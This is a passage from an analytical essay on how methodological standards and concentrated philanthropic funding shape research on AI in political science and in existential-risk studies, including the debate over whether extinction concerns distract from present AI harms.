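A study of an AI race between states would normally belong to international relations. Assuming that 81 per cent of that subfield's quantitative articles are explanatory, as in the discipline as a whole, design-based studies make up only about 9 per cent of everything it publishes. Like most work in the subfield, a historical case study or a formal model of a race would not be design-based.

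The number of articles has also grown so much that non-quantitative work can fall as a share of the total while increasing in number. The collection contains 1,546 articles from 2003 and 8,109 from 2023. About 4,200 of the 2023 articles were not quantitative, nearly three times the collection's total for 2003. These counts depend partly on which articles Torreblanca and colleagues could obtain in full, but they give no sign that qualitative and theoretical work is disappearing.

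The pressure is probably stronger near the top of the profession. At the highest-ranked universities, design-based studies make up about half of authors' explanatory quantitative work, compared with about 28 per cent at universities ranked around fortieth. In the *American Political Science Review*, a leading journal, the share is 57 per cent. Someone hoping for a post at one of those universities may therefore feel more pressure than the discipline-wide figures suggest.

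More importantly, Torreblanca and colleagues recorded methods and broad subfields, so their data cannot show which questions researchers stopped asking. Suppose a discipline publishes 100 explanatory quantitative articles on public opinion and 100 on state formation each year. At first 30 of the opinion studies are design-based, and twenty years later 80 are, while none of the state formation studies are in either year. The design-based share of the 200 articles rises from 15 to 40 per cent, the same rise as among explanatory quantitative articles in political science, even though the discipline publishes as much on state formation as before. Huber worried in 2013 that the new standards would narrow the questions people ask. Testing this would require tracking topics as well as methods.

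### Dafoe's advice to students

A student choosing a thesis topic has to satisfy a supervisor before any journal. In 2018 Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that much of the work on transformative AI might be possible inside universities, though nobody knew exactly how. He advised political science students to present AI as an example of something the discipline already studied, such as industrial policy or technologies with both civilian and military uses. Few professors worked on transformative AI, but at Oxford and Yale he had found many who would supervise a student whose framing fitted "an existing scholarly vocabulary".

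Dafoe's advice is evidence that an experienced insider thought framing affected a student's chances, but not that departments rejected good questions about AI, since he was describing professors who were willing to help. The advice was also more about vocabulary than method. Students in most disciplines have to connect a new subject to a familiar one, and doing so may require only a different introduction. The framing matters more if it changes the question. A student who presents AI as industrial policy may end up studying subsidies for national champions and never ask whether governments would cut safety work.

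Dafoe's career does not support the simple claim that causal identification drove AI out of political science. He began a doctorate in science and technology studies at Cornell, hoping to study AI and humanity, but found that the department favoured a social constructivist approach, which treats technology largely as a product of society and has little in common with the credibility revolution. He then moved to political science to study AI's effects on work, and by his own account became distracted by great-power politics and war. His plan to return to AI only after tenure suggests that he saw some professional risk in the subject, though he did not say so.

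He also worked by both sets of standards. In 2024 he and two colleagues published an article on placebo tests, which check whether a research design finds an effect where there should be none. Torreblanca and colleagues cite it when discussing how researchers can avoid false positives.

Other political scientists may have avoided AI for different reasons. Farrell, for instance, thought the technical complexity and the debates about machine intelligence had discouraged his colleagues. To separate these reasons from the effect of methodological standards, researchers would need to see the proposals that students abandoned or rewrote, but universities rarely keep those.

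### Moral assumptions in the study of extinction

The most detailed criticism of AI risk research's standards came from two people who worked at its leading institutes, Carla Zoe Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they examined the wider study of existential risk, meaning risks of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss. They argued that the field's dominant approach builds a particular moral outlook into its definitions, and that this outlook affects which dangers researchers consider important.

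Cremer and Kemp call it the "techno-utopian approach". People who hold it usually believe that more happy lives are better whenever they occur, that humans should be able to develop into something beyond our present species, and that effects on the distant future matter most. Nick Bostrom's influential definition of an existential catastrophe is one that permanently prevents humanity from reaching technological maturity. Cremer and Kemp point out that this definition puts extinction in a nuclear war in the same category as a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress.

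This outlook can strongly affect a choice between projects. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10¹⁶ future people. On that estimate, a research project that lowered the probability of extinction by one in a million would save an average of 10¹⁰ future lives, more than the number of people alive today. No project to reduce bias in welfare decisions could match that. If the researcher counted only the 8 billion people now living, the same project would save 8,000 lives on average. That might still be a good use of money, but people could weigh it against other projects in the ordinary way.

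The philosopher Toby Ord later offered a more neutral definition, in which an existential risk is one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord would postpone a full discussion of what that potential is until humanity has reached safety, but Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can identify all the threats to it without first knowing what it is. The definition also does not specify how much potential must be lost or how likely the loss must be, so two careful researchers could disagree about whether the same danger qualifies.

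Cremer and Kemp use citations to show how dominant the approach had become. By May 2021, two of Bostrom's papers had 1,046 citations between them, while a 2018 paper that proposed an alternative had 24. Part of the gap arises because Bostrom's papers date from 2002 and 2013 and had much longer to collect citations. They still averaged about 39 per paper per year, about five times the alternative's 8. However, citation counts do not show whether people cited Bostrom because they agreed with him.

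Cremer and Kemp's example from AI concerns the choice of remedies. Ord considered AI the largest source of existential risk in the next hundred years, yet his book recommended research on safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) rather than delaying or stopping AI. Cremer and Kemp noticed that people in the field were more willing to restrict dangerous biological research than AI, and suggested that these people might want advanced AI too much to oppose it. That description is now out of date, because in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, one of the organisations whose funding Cremer and Kemp discuss, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

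Much research on AI governance also does not depend on the moral outlook they criticise. Dafoe argued in 2018 that even if AI stopped improving, existing technology could lead to mass unemployment, global monopolies, pervasive surveillance and a less stable nuclear balance. Someone who cares only about people alive today has reason to study all four.

Cremer and Kemp's main remedy would bring the field closer to empirical social science. They want to separate the ethics of extinction from the study of what causes catastrophes, because researchers can study causes without agreeing on the value of future people. They would also involve the public in deciding which risks are worth taking. They do not compare the research that citizens would choose with the research that specialists would choose, so it is unclear whether public involvement would improve the choice of questions.

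### Money from a few donors

The financial part of the complaint is easier to document. The following sums come from Cremer and Kemp and date from December 2021.

| Recipient or purpose | Main source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, at its start | Elon Musk | $10 million |
| Future of Humanity Institute | Open Philanthropy | over $14 million |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Open Philanthropy | $55 million |
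| Grants on potential risks from AI | Open Philanthropy | $196 million |

Open Philanthropy is a foundation established by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Adding the amounts together could count some grants twice, because the total for AI may include grants to the centres. Cremer and Kemp also note that some of the AI grants had nothing to do with existential risk.

More recently, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), from the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, reported that Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The earlier figure of $196 million covers a different category, so the difference between the two does not measure growth. Neither figure shows how much went to AI governance, and most alignment research is technical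 work that political scientists would not do anyway.

These sums show that a few donors had the means to shape the field. Showing that they did so would require evidence that researchers changed or dropped projects to please them, or that good proposals failed because donors disliked the question. A large donor may also finance a variety of views. For example, Lohn's brief on alternatives to a single probability of catastrophe came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy's money helped establish.

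Funding has also become more varied. AlgorithmWatch itself mentions the Alignment Project, a British programme funded by governments, industry, venture capital and philanthropists. Research on present harms has wealthy supporters too. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced that they would spend more than $200 million on AI that serves the public interest, including work on harms to democracy and workers. The announcement and AlgorithmWatch's figure cover different periods and activities, so comparing them can't show which side has more money.

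Loi and colleagues also argue that methods for estimating risk can hide some dangers. Violations of human rights might weaken democracy, which might make governments less able to cooperate and so leave them unable to deal with a threat to civilisation. They consider this path as plausible as catastrophe from misaligned AI, but suspect that longtermists neglect it because shorter causal chains are easier to model. Dafoe made the same complaint about political scientists, whom he accused of preferring questions that suited their methods.

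Loi and colleagues acknowledge that only empirical research could show how common the bias is. They note in a footnote that a prominent longtermist essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse includes autocracies strengthened by AI among the great challenges ahead, which suggests that the bias is not universal. The path they describe also resembles the structural risks that Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked political scientists to study.

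### Testing the distraction charge

Some critics go further and say concern about extinction takes attention away from harms AI already causes. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Big bang, low bar* replies that the worse a possible disaster would be, the lower its probability must be before people can safely ignore it. That is a reason to discuss extinction, but it leaves open whether doing so takes attention away from other problems.

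Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, makes a related accusation about AGI. His paper *The Myth of AGI* traces fears of an AGI disaster to three connected fallacies. The version published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), describes AGI in its subtitle as an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance". Even if the fears are mistaken, the claim that they distract needs separate evidence, because mistaken fears can coexist with effective work on other problems.

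Surveys and studies of rhetoric have not provided that evidence. Tech Policy Press' *Most researchers do not believe AGI is imminent* argues that AGI distracts from better-defined goals, and cites a poll in which 77 per cent of experts would rather design AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits than pursue AGI directly. But people who fear extinction from AGI would presumably give the same answer, so the poll is better evidence against AI companies' pursuit of AGI than against research on its dangers.

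Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, argue that stories about AI risk can narrow the policies governments consider. They compare one text from each of three groups: people who fear AI will cause human extinction, people who want faster progress, and critics of AI's present harms. The comparison shows how the three stories differ, but three texts cannot show how budgets changed.

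The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the charge on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its possible benefits. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones, and reading about catastrophe did not make immediate harms seem less worrying.

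The experiments would very likely have detected a large effect. If Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants evenly among three experiments and three kinds of headline, each group had 1,200 people. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop in concern of about 0.11 standard deviations, which would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 45th. The experiments could still have missed a smaller effect, or one that builds up over years of news coverage.

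The University of Zurich, where both researchers work, reported Hoes's conclusion that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems. This is a fair reading of the experiment. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far when it treats the experiment as refuting the distraction charge in general. A person can become more worried about one danger without becoming less worried about another, but money that a foundation spends on one danger is no longer available for the other.

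The experiment therefore provides little evidence about research budgets. Whether grants for AI safety took money from research on present harms depends on what the donors would otherwise have funded. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator known for its work on global health, so some of its AI money might otherwise have paid for malaria nets. In that case the AI grants would have displaced spending on public health rather than research on biased algorithms. A foundation that already funded AI ethics and then moved its grants to extinction risk would be a clearer example of distraction.

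With a small change, Hoes and Gilardi's experiment could address this question more directly. After reading the headlines, participants could divide $100 of public money among several AI problems and some unrelated causes. Repeating the experiment with foundation staff and research council members would be more informative, since they make funding decisions. Researchers could also track grants over time to see whether funders that began to support work on extinction gave less to work on present harms than similar funders that did not.

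### When selection does harm

The best-supported claim about both fields is that their standards influence what people study. In political science, the evidence is mainly a change in methods, rewards for using the new ones, and Dafoe's advice. In AI risk research, it is mainly the content of the definitions and the concentration of funding. Neither side has shown how many questions its opponents would have studied under different standards.

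The claim of harm is much harder to support, because researchers have good reason to prefer questions they can answer. Suppose answering a question about an AI race would be worth 10 units, but a year's work has only a 5 per cent chance of producing a credible answer. Answering a question about public opinion would be worth 1 unit, with an 80 per cent chance of success. On average, a year spent studying the race is worth 0.5 units and a year spent studying public opinion is worth 0.8. Studying the race would be the better choice only if its chance of success exceeded 8 per cent.

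Nobody knows these values for real questions. The balance would also change as more people chose the same subject, since the hundredth survey experiment on attitudes to AI is likely to add less than the first. A discipline could therefore do harm even if every researcher made a reasonable choice, because nobody is responsible for making sure that some people study the race. The same applies if most AI risk researchers model a sudden takeover and few study the slow erosion of institutions that worries Loi and colleagues.

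There is even less evidence that either side would choose better questions for the other. A foundation could start to test this by asking a panel of empirical political scientists and a panel of AI risk researchers to rank the same 50 proposals on AI, with names and institutions removed. If the rankings differed, the foundation would know which questions each side's standards favour.

To learn which panel chose better, the foundation could fund a random half of the proposals on which the panels disagreed. A few years later, independent reviewers could judge what the funded projects had added, using criteria that both panels had accepted at the start. They might ask whether other researchers had used the data, whether predictions made for specific dates had come true, and whether officials had changed a decision because of the findings. They could then compare these results with what the unfunded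 applicants had managed to do without the money. Projects about a catastrophe decades away would be the hardest to judge, so the panels would have to agree in advance on what such a project should achieve in its first few years.
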